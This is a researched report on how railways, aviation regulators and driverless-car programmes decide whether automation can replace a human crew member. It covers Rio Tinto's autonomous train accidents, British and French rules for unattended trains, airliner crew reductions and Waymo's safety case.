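On 3 September 2022, the rear wagons of a loaded driverless train derailed on the line from the Gudai-Darri mine. Australian Mining Review's *Authority investigates driverless vehicle accident* reports that ONRSR investigated and that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, declined to do so. In June 2023, 30 wagons derailed 20 km from the port of Dampier. In February 2024, another driverless train, running empty, derailed 120 km from Dampier. Mining Technology's *Rio Tinto’s autonomous train has derailed in Western Australia* describes the 2023 and 2024 derailments as similar.

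Without a published cause, nobody outside the company can say whether a driver would have prevented any of them. A driver at the front can see very little of a wagon 2 km behind. But drivers may feel rough track and report it before a later train derails there, the kind of unwritten duty British guidance mentions. Taking drivers off 90% of trains removes most of those reports, so the railway needs another way to find the same defects.

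### The collision of May 2024

The clearest case for keeping a driver aboard is a collision on 13 May 2024, though the main account comes from a party to the dispute. According to the Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024), a driverless train broke in two the evening before, after applying too much power over the top of a hill. Workers took the front part away and returned for the other 222 wagons. Shortly after midnight, a second driverless train ran into the back of those wagons while six workers were at the far end.

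The union believes controllers sent an "on-site override" to the wrong train. This command lets a recovery locomotive approach a disabled train while a driver aboard the locomotive watches the track and stops short of the disabled train. A train that receives the command brakes if its driver does not respond within 30 seconds. A supervisor had to check and approve the controller's work, so on this account the supervisor did not catch the error.

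According to the union, a "Mayday" warning went out by radio at about 12:10 a.m. and the collision happened at about 12:23. If those times are right, a driver on the second train would have had more than ten minutes to hear the warning and brake, several times as long as needed. The union does not explain why nobody in Perth stopped the train remotely.

ONRSR first described a different accident. Its spokesperson, quoted in Mining Magazine's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (2024), said that a recovery train had reportedly hit the train it was sent to recover, and that ONRSR was asking about the signalling and whether people had followed it. A recovery train normally has a driver, so driverless operation would not have mattered in that version. But Mining Weekly's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* reports the company as saying that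 an autonomous train had hit stationary wagons, which fits the union's account better. Rio Tinto also said that nobody was nearby, and it rejected the union's claims.

Rio Tinto suspended the override, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024), and fully reopened the line within about a week. It did not put drivers back on the trains. The suspension makes the union's explanation more likely, though Rio Tinto may have suspended the override only as a precaution while it investigated.

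If the union is right, no amount of running with drivers aboard would have revealed this danger, because a driver would have been there to respond whenever a train received the override. The union also says that Rio Tinto had introduced the override only recently, after an earlier collision at Marandoo. If so, the 3 million km run in 2017 and 2018 could not have tested it.

The trial was also too short to measure how often serious accidents happen. The four accidents between September 2022 and May 2024 occurred over about 13.5 million train-km, or one per 3.4 million km. At that rate, a 3-million-km trial would pass without an accident about 41% of the time. The period begins and ends with an accident, so the true rate is probably lower, which would make an accident-free trial even less informative. A comparison with drivers would need the accident rate from before AutoHaul, counted in the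 same way. For the train that broke in two, it would help to know how often trains separated on that hill under drivers and how often they do under ATO.

### What outsiders can check

Rio Tinto does not have to publish its safety case, and independent investigations have not supplied the missing evidence. The ATSB did not pursue the 2024 collision, and Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reported that ONRSR was still investigating it. ONRSR's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) does not list the collision among its key investigations, although it does describe a driverless Sydney metro train that reached 99 km/h with a door open.

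Accidents involving ore trains with drivers are better documented in public. In November 2018, a loaded train belonging to BHP, a rival mining company, ran away in the Pilbara, and BHP deliberately derailed it. ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022) attributes the accident partly to poor risk assessment and to unclear communication of a safety-critical action to drivers. Another ore train with a driver hit stationary wagons near Weipa, in Queensland. ATSB's *Multiple safety actions taken in response to Weipa train collision* reports that the investigation found a weakness in the mounting of the driver's cab, and that the manufacturer then strengthened it. Because the ATSB published its findings, other railways could learn from both accidents.

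## British and French rules for unattended trains

Rio Tinto and its regulator had no precedent, so they had to agree on what evidence to require for a train with nobody aboard. Britain and France have published their requirements for passenger trains. The British requirements mainly cover what has to replace the driver, while the French ones cover in more detail what happens when a railway changes its software after approval.

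Britain had very few unattended trains when the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) issued its requirements for them in July 2024. Two years earlier, ORR had named the shuttles at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted airports as the main examples. Glasgow's subway was getting new trains, signalling and platform barriers so that it could run unattended. The requirements are guidance that supplements a legal duty to assess risks. They mostly set goals, so a railway can protect the platform edge with doors or with anything else that is equally effective.

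### What takes the driver's place

A driver who is unsure whether it is safe to leave simply doesn't start the train. ORR wants unattended trains to have the same default. Even with a clear signal, the train must stay where it is until its on-board system positively confirms that it is safe to move. At a platform, this requires that:

- no emergency alarm is active;
- every train door and platform door is closed, secured and clear of obstructions;
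- nothing is in the gap beside the train or on the track ahead.

A train that has stopped between stations needs a new confirmation. If none arrives within a set time, the railway must treat the train as failed and start recovering it. The drivers' union ASLEF had pointed out in its reply to the 2022 consultation, which ORR published, that the draft did not cover this case.

Under this rule, the train stays still if a signal is missing. The rule might not have prevented the Yokohama crash, because that train did confirm its direction, but from the wrong wires. Someone has to check at the design stage that each confirmation measures the right thing.

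ORR's other substitutes include these:

| What a driver does | What an unattended railway needs |
|---|---|
| Looks along the track | Detectors that look further ahead as the train goes faster |
| Feels a derailment | Automatic detection and braking, including in depots, and an alert so that controllers can stop other trains |
| Talks to passengers | A two-way voice link in every carriage, which alerts the control centre if it fails |
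| Notices slippery rails | Automatic detection of poor grip |
| Sees the state of the line after a closure | A run without passengers along the whole line if unattended service has stopped for more than 24 hours |
| Controls access to the cab | Limits on who can reach the hardware and software, including remotely |

Obstacle detection is probably the hardest of these. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, told ORR in 2022 that it knew of no on-board system that could detect an obstacle ahead, only systems that applied the emergency brake after the train had hit something. Trackside detectors existed, but often raised false alarms. The 2024 version requires forward detection only where it is necessary for safety and "so far as is reasonably practicable". A railway without forward detection would have to depend on keeping people and objects off the track.

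The check run after a 24-hour closure must be slow enough for the train to stop short of anything it detects. After repairs, a train without passengers has to run over the repaired section, however short the closure was. RSSB asked whether severe weather should also trigger a check run. ORR did not add this requirement, but it does tell railways to consider how they will notice severe weather without a driver.

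The limits on software access also apply after the line opens. The railway must look for attempted intrusions, test its defences routinely, and have a plan for proving that the system is safe after one. ASLEF had also wanted to prevent a train from starting while the panel over its manual controls was open, but the conditions for starting do not include this.

### A person decides on the restart

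When an obstacle detector stops an unattended train, the train must not set off again just because the detector no longer senses anything. An authorised and competent person has to release it, after recording:

1. the suspected cause;
2. that someone has resolved the cause, and how;
3. that it is safe to continue.

The Office of Rail and Road applies the same rule when doors have failed to close after a set number of attempts and when somebody has opened a door without permission. If there is a fire on the line, the person must record that the fire poses no risk to the train before letting it pass.

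Removing the driver therefore automates thousands of routine starts a day but leaves a person to decide what to do in rare events. This is sensible because a train that has just stopped for an unknown object is in a situation its designers may not have foreseen. The records also give the railway a log of when it still needed a person, which is the evidence missing from the public accounts of Osaka and the Pilbara.

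RSSB doubted that a quick look would always reveal the cause, especially for faults between train doors and platform doors. The word "suspected" allows for this, but it also lets a controller release a train based on a guess.

ASLEF wanted the authorised person to inspect the train physically, because cameras fail and have blind spots. ORR left the person's location open, so it could be a controller several kilometres away. A good camera picture is probably enough when a bag is caught in a door, but it isn't enough for a possible derailment, as the Tokyo accident showed. But if somebody had to walk to every stopped train, passengers would spend longer in tunnels, and some would try to get out. Requiring a physical check for certain causes of a stop would make more sense, but the British guidance does not do this.

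The rule also depends on these events staying rare, but ORR sets no limit on how often they may happen. China's transport ministry does limit equipment faults. Before a fully automatic line opens, it must complete at least three months of trial running, including at least 20 consecutive days on the planned timetable in fully automatic mode. Platform doors may fail at most 0.8 times per 10,000 operations, compared with 1 on other lines, and signalling may fail at most 0.8 times per 10,000 train-km.

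A line with 2,000 station stops a day and 24 platform doors at each stop would have 48,000 door operations a day if the ministry counts each door separately. It could then have almost four door failures a day and still pass. Controllers can give four failures proper attention, but if they had as many alarms as Washington's controllers had in 2009, recording a decision for each would soon become a formality.

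Limits like these are also easy to test, since twenty days is long enough to tell whether doors fail four or forty times a day.

### Passengers who leave by themselves

The most common objection to unattended trains is about evacuation. RSSB warned of "people panicking and making their own decisions to self-evacuate". ASLEF argued that staff aboard could react immediately, and that the draft did not make clear how anyone would reach or move a train in a tunnel. In *Driverless metro*, an Australian rail union's version of the argument, Maconochie imagines hundreds of passengers trying to escape through the front of a Sydney train in the dark, with other trains close behind.

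People who climb down onto a metro track may touch a live rail or walk in front of another train. The Office of Rail and Road therefore requires sensors on the doors. If somebody forces a door open, the train must make an emergency stop, controllers must get an alert so that other trains can stop, and the railway must discharge the electrical supply. These measures should protect passengers from live rails and other trains if they all take effect before the first passenger reaches the ground. A passenger could still fall while climbing down, and cutting the power may strand other trains nearby.

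Ideally, passengers have no reason to leave the train. The voice link has to keep working through a power failure for as long as the worst foreseeable incident would last. The railway also needs an evacuation plan, with timings, for every part of the line. To move a failed train, the railway can send someone to drive it from an onboard console, drive it remotely with a clear view of the track, or bring up a recovery train.

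The plan must be at least as effective as having staff on the train, both at keeping control and at getting people out promptly. This is hard to achieve when the nearest employee may be at the next station, but ORR sets no maximum time and does not ask for a drill. The timings in a railway's plan are estimates until it has tried to reach a full train in the middle of a tunnel at rush hour.

A driver does not always keep passengers away from live rails. In November 2017, a faulty component stopped a train with about 450 people aboard near Peckham Rye station in London. After talking to controllers, technicians and the signaller, the driver began sending passengers down the steps from his cab, very close to a live rail. Unions are right that staff aboard can calm people and see what is happening, but they also need good instructions and confirmation that the power is off.

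### Doors and the platform gap

ASLEF has a stronger example to support having a driver check the platform before departure. On London's Jubilee line, a driver about to leave saw a small hand reaching up from the track, where a five-year-old boy had fallen between the train and the platform. According to HuffPost's *Driverless Tube Trains Condemned As Driver Saves Trapped Boy From Injury*, ASLEF said all the automatic devices had shown the platform to be clear.

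At platforms without doors, ORR requires detectors along the whole gap between an unattended train and the platform. The train must brake if they sense something while any part of it is still in the station. At platforms with doors, ORR's rule covers the space between the train and the doors but does not expressly mention the gap below the platform edge. RSSB had asked for detection there because a passenger can still fall in while boarding, a danger RATP also found at Bastille.

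At least one passenger has died at the doors of a driverless line. On 22 January 2022, a platform door caught an elderly woman as she was leaving a train on Shanghai's Line 15. Staff freed her, but she died, according to Global Times' *Shanghai metro passenger dies after being caught in platform screen door* (2022). The operating company was still investigating the cause at the time. Nobody can tell from the public account whether a driver would have saved her, because it leaves out whether the train moved and whether the door sensed her.

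Trains with operators have similar accidents. In April 2022, a train in Massachusetts closed its doors on a passenger's upper body, dragged him along the platform and killed him. The door interlock should have prevented the train from moving, but the NTSB found that a short circuit in the interlock had let the train apply power. An unattended train with the same fault could also get a false confirmation that its doors had closed.

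A railway can apply the equivalence test to these tasks only if it knows how well people do them, and there is little evidence of this. After a man died at Stratford station in London, on the track under a train that was driving automatically with an operator aboard, a coroner found no clear data that training operators to watch the track had improved their performance, according to Leigh Day, the law firm representing his family. Stratford also still lacked the recommended technology for detecting people on the track. If London lacks data on how often its operators notice someone in time, a new railway can hardly calculate whether its detectors do better, and will have to base its case on what the detectors can sense and how quickly the train can stop.

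### Lines that keep an attendant anyway

Some railways have equipment for unattended running but still put someone on every train. RTSC, a research centre that compares metros, calls this "attended GoA4". It found in 2015 that some metros use attendants for reasons such as customer service, even though the trains can run without them. As in Nuremberg, such a line's record is weaker evidence for removing staff than its grade of automation suggests.

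The signalling on Line 2 in Shaoxing, in eastern China, meets GoA4, but an attendant has a safety duty to stand at the front and watch the track continuously. On the night of 13 September 2025, an empty train running in fully automatic mode hit four cleaners, killing three and seriously injuring the fourth, according to the provincial government's investigation report, *绍兴市“9·13”轨道交通2号线列车撞击事故调查报告* (2025).

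The cleaners had finished one parked train and were walking to another on a second siding. Station staff had switched on protection that keeps automatic trains out of both sidings, but not off the main track. The official path between the sidings was only 30 cm wide in places, so staff usually asked controllers to protect the main track and walked there instead. That night the cleaners took the main track without anyone asking controllers to protect it. Another attendant, who was supposed to guide them, saw them going the wrong way and followed them.

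The attendant on the approaching train saw people on the track at 23:25:06. The emergency brakes began to work three seconds later. The train hit the cleaners 5 to 7 seconds into the braking and stopped 16 seconds into it. If it slowed steadily, it had lost only about 30 to 45% of its speed when it hit them.

Investigators found that this attendant had been watching throughout and responded correctly. He probably made the impact less severe but could not prevent it. The British rules would have helped more. When staff must go onto the track at sidings used by unattended trains, the Office of Rail and Road wants the railway to also block the adjacent tracks. In Shaoxing that would probably have included the main track, although a wall partly separated it from the sidings.

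### French safety files and assessors

In France, the prefect, who represents the state locally, authorises new metro lines. STRMTG, a state service for the safety of ropeways, trams and metros, carries out the technical review. The applicant submits a preliminary safety file, a file on the planned tests and then the final safety file, which contains the full safety demonstration. For projects that automate urban lines, a decree of April 2025 removed an earlier step, the safety definition file.

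An independent assessor, which STRMTG must approve, examines the design, construction and planned operation. The 2025 decree guarantees assessors eight working days to write their report after receiving the final documents, according to STRMTG's *Activity Report 2025*. The applicant must send any changes to the prefect at least 15 days before the end of the state's review. These rules make it harder to rush the people who check the file, but eight days is enough only if the assessor has followed the project from early on.

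France has few approved assessors, and they are generally small. STRMTG's director, Daniel Pfeiffer, writes that the service is trying to strengthen them and add more. A small firm might find it hard to cover every technical subject or to resist pressure from an important client.

The approval process does come under time pressure. When Besançon and Montpellier introduced new trams in 2025, STRMTG found the timetable for producing the files very tight. It let the cities settle some issues after the trams entered service if those issues were not serious enough to delay the opening. Those trams have drivers, but new metro lines go through the same kind of approval.

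### Four classes of software change

Opening day is not the end of development. France has been automating metro lines or updating their automation in Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Lille, and the companies have made many changes after putting the systems into service. Some of these changes affected reliability and could affect safety. In June 2025, STRMTG's *Attendus des services de l’Etat sur les modifications d’automatisme de conduite* (2025) set out four classes of change:

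| Change to the automatic driving system | What the state receives | Usual review time |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on safety, and not in a safety function | An entry in the annual report, or a notice | None given |
| No effect on safety, but in a safety function | A notice; someone else must also review the change | None given |
| An effect on safety, but not substantial | A "file of intent" with an independent reviewer's opinion | 2 months |
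| Substantial | A preliminary safety file and a new safety file | 5 months |

A change is substantial if it alters the safety demonstration in the existing safety file. If a system has no such file, a change is substantial when it notably alters the safety functions or requires new technology.

Under this definition, whether a change is substantial depends on the safety argument, not on the amount of code changed. Changing a single number, such as the braking rate that the software assumes on wet rails, is substantial if the safety file relies on the old number. Rewriting thousands of lines of code that control the passenger displays might need only an entry in the annual report.

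For a change that affects safety but is not substantial, the file of intent must justify that classification, list every technical difference from the existing system, and show that safety has not got worse. The company describes the tests, the reviewer's competence and independence, and any follow-up, such as a periodic review after the change.

This comparison is between the system before and after the change. It is easier than a comparison with a driver, because the railway can run both versions of the software through the same tests and has service records for the old one. But a long series of changes could each reduce safety by too little to detect, and the reductions could add up. Periodically comparing the current system with the version in the original safety file would guard against this.

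The scheme's main weakness is that the company classifies each change first. If its engineers wrongly believe that a change has no effect on safety and lies outside the safety functions, no independent reviewer has to look at it. The engineers in Yokohama made a similar mistake when they changed which wires indicated the train's direction. Independent review of changes to safety functions is therefore valuable even when the company expects no effect, because the reviewer may disagree.

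If the union's account of Rio Tinto's "on-site override" is right, the override is another change that would have needed this kind of review. The 2024 British requirements have no comparable classes of change, so British railways rely on the general law on risk assessment.

### Trying out an innovation

The 2025 decree also created a separate procedure for experiments, which STRMTG's *Dossier de Gestion de l'Innovation* (2026) explains. A company can test a vehicle on a line already in service, even if the vehicle is not authorised for that line, as long as it carries no passengers. The guide also covers modified versions of vehicles already authorised on the line.

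The company must identify the dangers to the public and to the line's existing passengers, justify its precautions, and say who does what during the tests and in an emergency. An approved assessor evaluates the precautions. The state judges only whether the experiment is safe to carry out, not whether it is worthwhile.

The prefect has one month to check that the file is complete and then two months to decide whether to approve the test, though the second period stops if the prefect asks for more documents. If the prefect doesn't answer within the two months, the request is refused.

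Approval covers only the tests. A company that later wants to carry passengers still has to complete the ordinary safety files, however well the tests went.

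## Airliner cockpits: one crew member removed, the next one kept

Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots, until regulators accepted that two pilots could do the work. Aircraft makers have since proposed letting one pilot fly alone while the other sleeps, and perhaps later for the whole flight. Researchers commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to study the idea concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show the first step to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

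### What the flight engineer did

The flight engineer usually sat behind the pilots at a side panel and managed the engines, fuel, electrical supply and cabin pressure. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the job to the mechanics Pan American began carrying in 1933 to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. By 1947, airlines were arguing that domestic flights no longer needed such repairs. From 1948, the US authorities nevertheless required a flight engineer on aircraft with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes).

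An aircraft's weight is a poor guide to its crew's workload. In 1965, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test. A manufacturer now had to show that its proposed crew was sufficient for safe operation, given each person's tasks and the controls they could reach. The FAA approved the DC-9 with two pilots that year. Its designers had simplified the systems and put all the flight controls within reach of either pilot, which let them automate some of the engineer's tasks, give some to the pilots and eliminate others.

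Pilots' unions resisted the move to two-person crews. United Airlines flew the Boeing 737 with three people in the cockpit until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, although the FAA had certified it for two. When the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, with two pilots in 1980, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected, and President Reagan appointed a task force to review the decision within 120 days. Its members were a former head of the FAA, who served as chairman, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. None worked for an airline, a manufacturer or a union.

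### Testing the workload of two pilots

Douglas, the manufacturer, relied partly on time-line analysis, in which engineers list the crew's actions in each phase of a flight and compare the time they take with the time available. It compared the DC-9-80 with the previous version, which already had a crew of two. Douglas conceded that time-line analysis counts physical actions but misses mental effort. ALPA added that averages can hide the few minutes when a crew has too much to do.

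Douglas and FAA pilots also flew the aircraft as if they were working for an airline. Each team flew for three days in a row, by day and night, in busy airspace, with equipment failures and simulated emergencies that included a pilot's collapse. The evaluation team agreed unanimously that two people could operate the aircraft safely. ALPA pointed out that the pilots had made many errors even though their workload never became high, and wanted a simulator trial comparing crews of two and three.

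The task force decided against comparing two- and three-person crews directly because it thought that differences in training, experience and personality would hide any effect of crew size in a practical experiment. It may have been right, but as a result nobody directly measured what the third person contributed. The workload tests showed that two people could finish the listed tasks in time, which was what the regulation required, but not that they would catch as many mistakes as three.

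### The accident record

The task force had something that railways seldom have when they remove a driver, a long service record without the person in question. Two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures in over 14 years. For 1971 to 1980, McLucas and colleagues compared the accident rates of US passenger jets:

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
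| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

An accident counted as crew-related if federal investigators named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor. The large difference in the first row came mostly from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, and such injuries have little to do with crew size.

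Two-person crews had slightly fewer crew-related accidents per departure than three-person crews, but about 65% more per flight hour. The two rates differ because two-person jets flew for about 55 minutes per departure, and three-person jets for nearly twice as long. The task force preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen near airports. That is reasonable, but the hourly rate would better reflect a flight engineer's help during a long cruise.

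The rates imply 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three. With so few accidents, the two-person rate per departure could plausibly have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to 1.4 times it (a rough 95% interval). The task force called the two records "statistically indistinguishable" but concluded that two-person aircraft were "at least as safe". The data do not establish the second claim, because a moderate increase in crew-related accidents could have gone unnoticed.

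Two-person and three-person crews also tended to fly different aircraft. The 737 allowed a fairer comparison because some airlines flew it with two people and others with three, and the task force found no significant difference between the two crew sizes on that aircraft either.

Some evidence supported keeping the third crew member. In pilots' reports of near collisions that a three-person crew had noticed in time to avoid, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. Two-person crews also reported more departures from their assigned altitude. The task force gave these reports little weight because they were voluntary and unverified. It gave more attention to 12 approach and landing accidents with three-person crews, in which the third person had warned of a deviation only twice. But, as with train drivers, accident records leave out the accidents that a warning prevented.

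The task force concluded that the FAA had acted properly and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It also expected the Boeing 757 and 767 to be safe with two crew members, as long as flights longer than about eight hours carried relief crews.

Two-person cockpits became standard and have remained so. Airline accident rates have fallen greatly since 1981, but airlines also gained collision warnings, more reliable engines and better training over the same period, so the trend doesn't show how the smaller crew affected safety. If it added any danger, those improvements outweighed it. ALPA, the union that fought the two-person crew, now describes it in *Aviation's Safeguard* as rigorously tested and proven safe.

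### One pilot awake for two and a half hours

European rules require two pilots on passenger jets. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that crew members can rest while two others fly. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so a long flight would need fewer pilots. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the study that the Dutch and German aerospace research centres did for EASA. The researchers first listed what two pilots do in normal flight and in emergencies, much like the task analysis in Paris, and then asked what would change in each situation if one pilot was asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, one on sleep and boredom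 in an Airbus A320 and one on failures in an A350.

In the experiments, the resting pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear a briefing. European guidance already allows pilots to nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes. The proposal extends this practice by enough to create new problems. For example, the pilot flying could not leave the seat to use the toilet, and healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average.

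When one pilot falls ill or asleep, the other can notice, ask a question and take over. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice, and never more than four minutes. Manufacturers propose to monitor a lone pilot automatically, but Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could match a second pilot. A system that watches for odd control inputs works poorly during cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that is much slower than having a second pilot there, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. In the A320 experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

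**Sleep inertia**, the grogginess that follows waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The procedure in the experiments kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, but most participants had trouble following it. Captains in particular found it unrealistic to stand by during an emergency. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet (10,700 m), a person without oxygen can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask.

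The experiment did not find that crews handled an engine fire worse after an interrupted rest. This is weak evidence of safety because few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiment also did not test how one pilot would cope with a fire alone, since both pilots were there to deal with it.

During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. The researchers thought a computer could check some predictable tasks, but they found no substitute for a second pilot's judgement across all tasks.

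Some pilots became very busy after a complex failure in the A350 simulator, though crews varied widely. The researchers concluded that the autopilot would have to keep working, because the pilot could not fly the aircraft by hand and also complete the recovery. Waking the second pilot adds another task, since somebody has to explain what has happened.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is different from showing that the proposal is less safe. Manufacturers had not given them details of several systems meant to replace the second pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. Under a test that requires proof of equal safety, the missing information counts against the manufacturers. Douglas faced an easier test for the DC-9-80 in 1980, when it had to show only that two people were sufficient.

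### A check and a reserve

The flight engineer's duties were mostly visible. They included balancing the fuel, watching the engine temperatures and setting the cabin pressure, and designers could automate each of these or give the pilots a simpler control. The second pilot also has visible duties, such as using the radio, but watches the first pilot for errors and signs of illness as well. ALPA notes that two people side by side communicate through nods and gestures as well as words. A task analysis can include "notice that the other pilot is behaving strangely", but that entry does not specify what a machine should measure.

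The engineer also checked the pilots, as the unions argued in 1981, but removing the engineer still left a second pilot to check the first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a pilot makes 1,000 serious errors, a second pilot catches 900 of them, and an engineer catches half of the remaining 100. Removing the engineer doubles the uncaught errors from 50 to 100, and removing the second pilot as well raises them to 1,000, unless something else does the checking.

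The second pilot also serves as a reserve. McLucas and colleagues counted 59 cases in which a crew member became incapacitated on US airlines between 1971 and 1980, about one every two months, and none led to a fatal accident. A second pilot also helps in events no one anticipated, because a person can take on an unfamiliar task or question a plan that no longer makes sense. It is hard to specify this ability for a machine, and harder to test whether the machine has it.

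### Nowhere to stop

An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, which may be more than an hour away over an ocean. The nearest thing to a safe state is level flight on autopilot. If the first pilot has collapsed and everything else is working, that gives the second pilot time to wake up. At 900 km/h, the aircraft would cover about 525 km during 35 minutes of sleep inertia.

Level flight is unsafe if the aircraft is on fire or losing fuel or cabin pressure. The automation has to keep working after a failure, whereas much of a train's protection can just cut the power and apply the brakes.

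With only one pilot aboard, the aircraft would also have to choose an airport and land if that pilot collapsed, perhaps with help from the ground. FLYER shows an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls. A planned test with two pilots ready to intervene provides little evidence about how the aircraft would land after several systems had failed.

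### The makers, the unions and the regulator

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that new systems, training and help from the ground could make up for the missing pilot. They can also point out that one pilot already flies alone while the other naps. Longer rests might leave crews fresher, though the European researchers could not tell whether they would. The researchers expected little economic benefit unless regulators also allowed longer duty periods.

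Pilots' unions want automation to support two pilots. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told the UN's aviation body that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot "without compromising safety". The European study does not support so strong a claim, since its researchers left open whether better systems might make up for one. An ALPA white paper published by Cleared to Dream credits crews of at least two with preventing accidents in an estimated 50 million events. The figure is little help in choosing a crew size because it does not separate out the events that one pilot could have handled.

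EASA agreed with its researchers. It wanted more research and new technology before recommending any change (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what cockpits would need first, including systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups. AFM.aero expected Airbus to continue its own research (*European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, 2025). By September 2026, EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026), but there was no public sign that it had resumed work on smaller crews.

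### The second pilot returns to older business jets

The US FAA has brought back a second pilot on some small jets. It had certified older Cessna Citations for two pilots but let some pilots with special training fly them alone under exemptions. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ended those exemptions on 29 September 2026. The FAA said they did not provide an equivalent level of safety.

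The FAA found that these jets had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as Citation models approved for one pilot. This is poor evidence for requiring a second pilot, because both groups were flown by one pilot. The rate also doesn't account for how many hours each group flew. A better test would compare accidents per flight or per hour in the same older jets when flown by one pilot and by two. An owners' group has requested the FAA's data.

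The FAA found a better reason in the training records. It reviewed 14 exemption holders and withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13, because they had broken the conditions or failed to answer its questions. Some records were incomplete, some examiners had falsified their records, and some pilots had done required flight training in a ground device. The case for flying alone depended on pilots being specially trained, and the FAA could no longer be confident that they were.

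## Driverless cars: approval on a record of miles

The European researchers could not show that one pilot is as safe as two, partly because no airline has a record of flying with only one. But by the end of June 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, had a record of 271.3 million miles (437 million km) driven in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

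Mathematical proof, as used in Paris, can establish much less about a car. RATP's supplier could prove that two trains would never share a section of track because its engineers could define a section and say exactly when a train occupies it. Nobody can define as exactly how a child in a raincoat will appear in a camera image. The software that recognises people, traffic cones and hand signals learns from examples, so there is no full specification to prove it against. Engineers might prove that a car will keep a certain distance from an object it has detected, but they can't prove that it will detect the object, so they have to test the whole car and count what happens.

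### California's permits

Two state agencies control driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and how a company may run the vehicles. The company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply for a deployment permit to offer the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. After the DMV widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, the company still needed the commission's approval to serve San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

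No federal agency approves the cars in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls.

The California DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to The Robot Report, a company must now complete 50,000 miles in each testing stage and prepare a structured safety case. Meeting the mileage requirement proves very little by itself. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets it serves are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with the same crash rate would have about an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 800,000 miles, so most of the evidence at this stage has to come from the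 safety case.

According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, six have received a permit to test without one, and only Waymo has a permit for the final stage, deploying driverless cars.

### How Waymo decided to take the driver out

Waymo first drove millions of miles with trained operators aboard, as Rio Tinto did with its trains. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million of those miles. When an operator took over, engineers simulated what would have happened if the operator had done nothing, and they counted simulated collisions along with real ones. This is a good way to separate interventions that prevented a crash from those that were merely cautious, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated behavior of other road users is.

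Those miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions. Severe collisions are much rarer, so Waymo needed other evidence about them. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

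Waymo also had to choose a standard of human driving to compare the car with. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argues that beating drivers at their worst would be too easy, and that no measure available then was fully satisfactory. Waymo now judges the car's collision avoidance against a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. This standard is demanding because many human crashes happen because the driver was drunk or looking elsewhere.

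Waymo checks each new software release against its own criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and the way the company runs the service. Its safety case argues that this process leaves no "unreasonable risk". That differs from the equivalence test, because a car could beat the average driver and still pose a risk that Waymo considers unreasonable, or do worse than the average driver without posing such a risk. Waymo uses the crash record to check the safety case once the cars are on the road.

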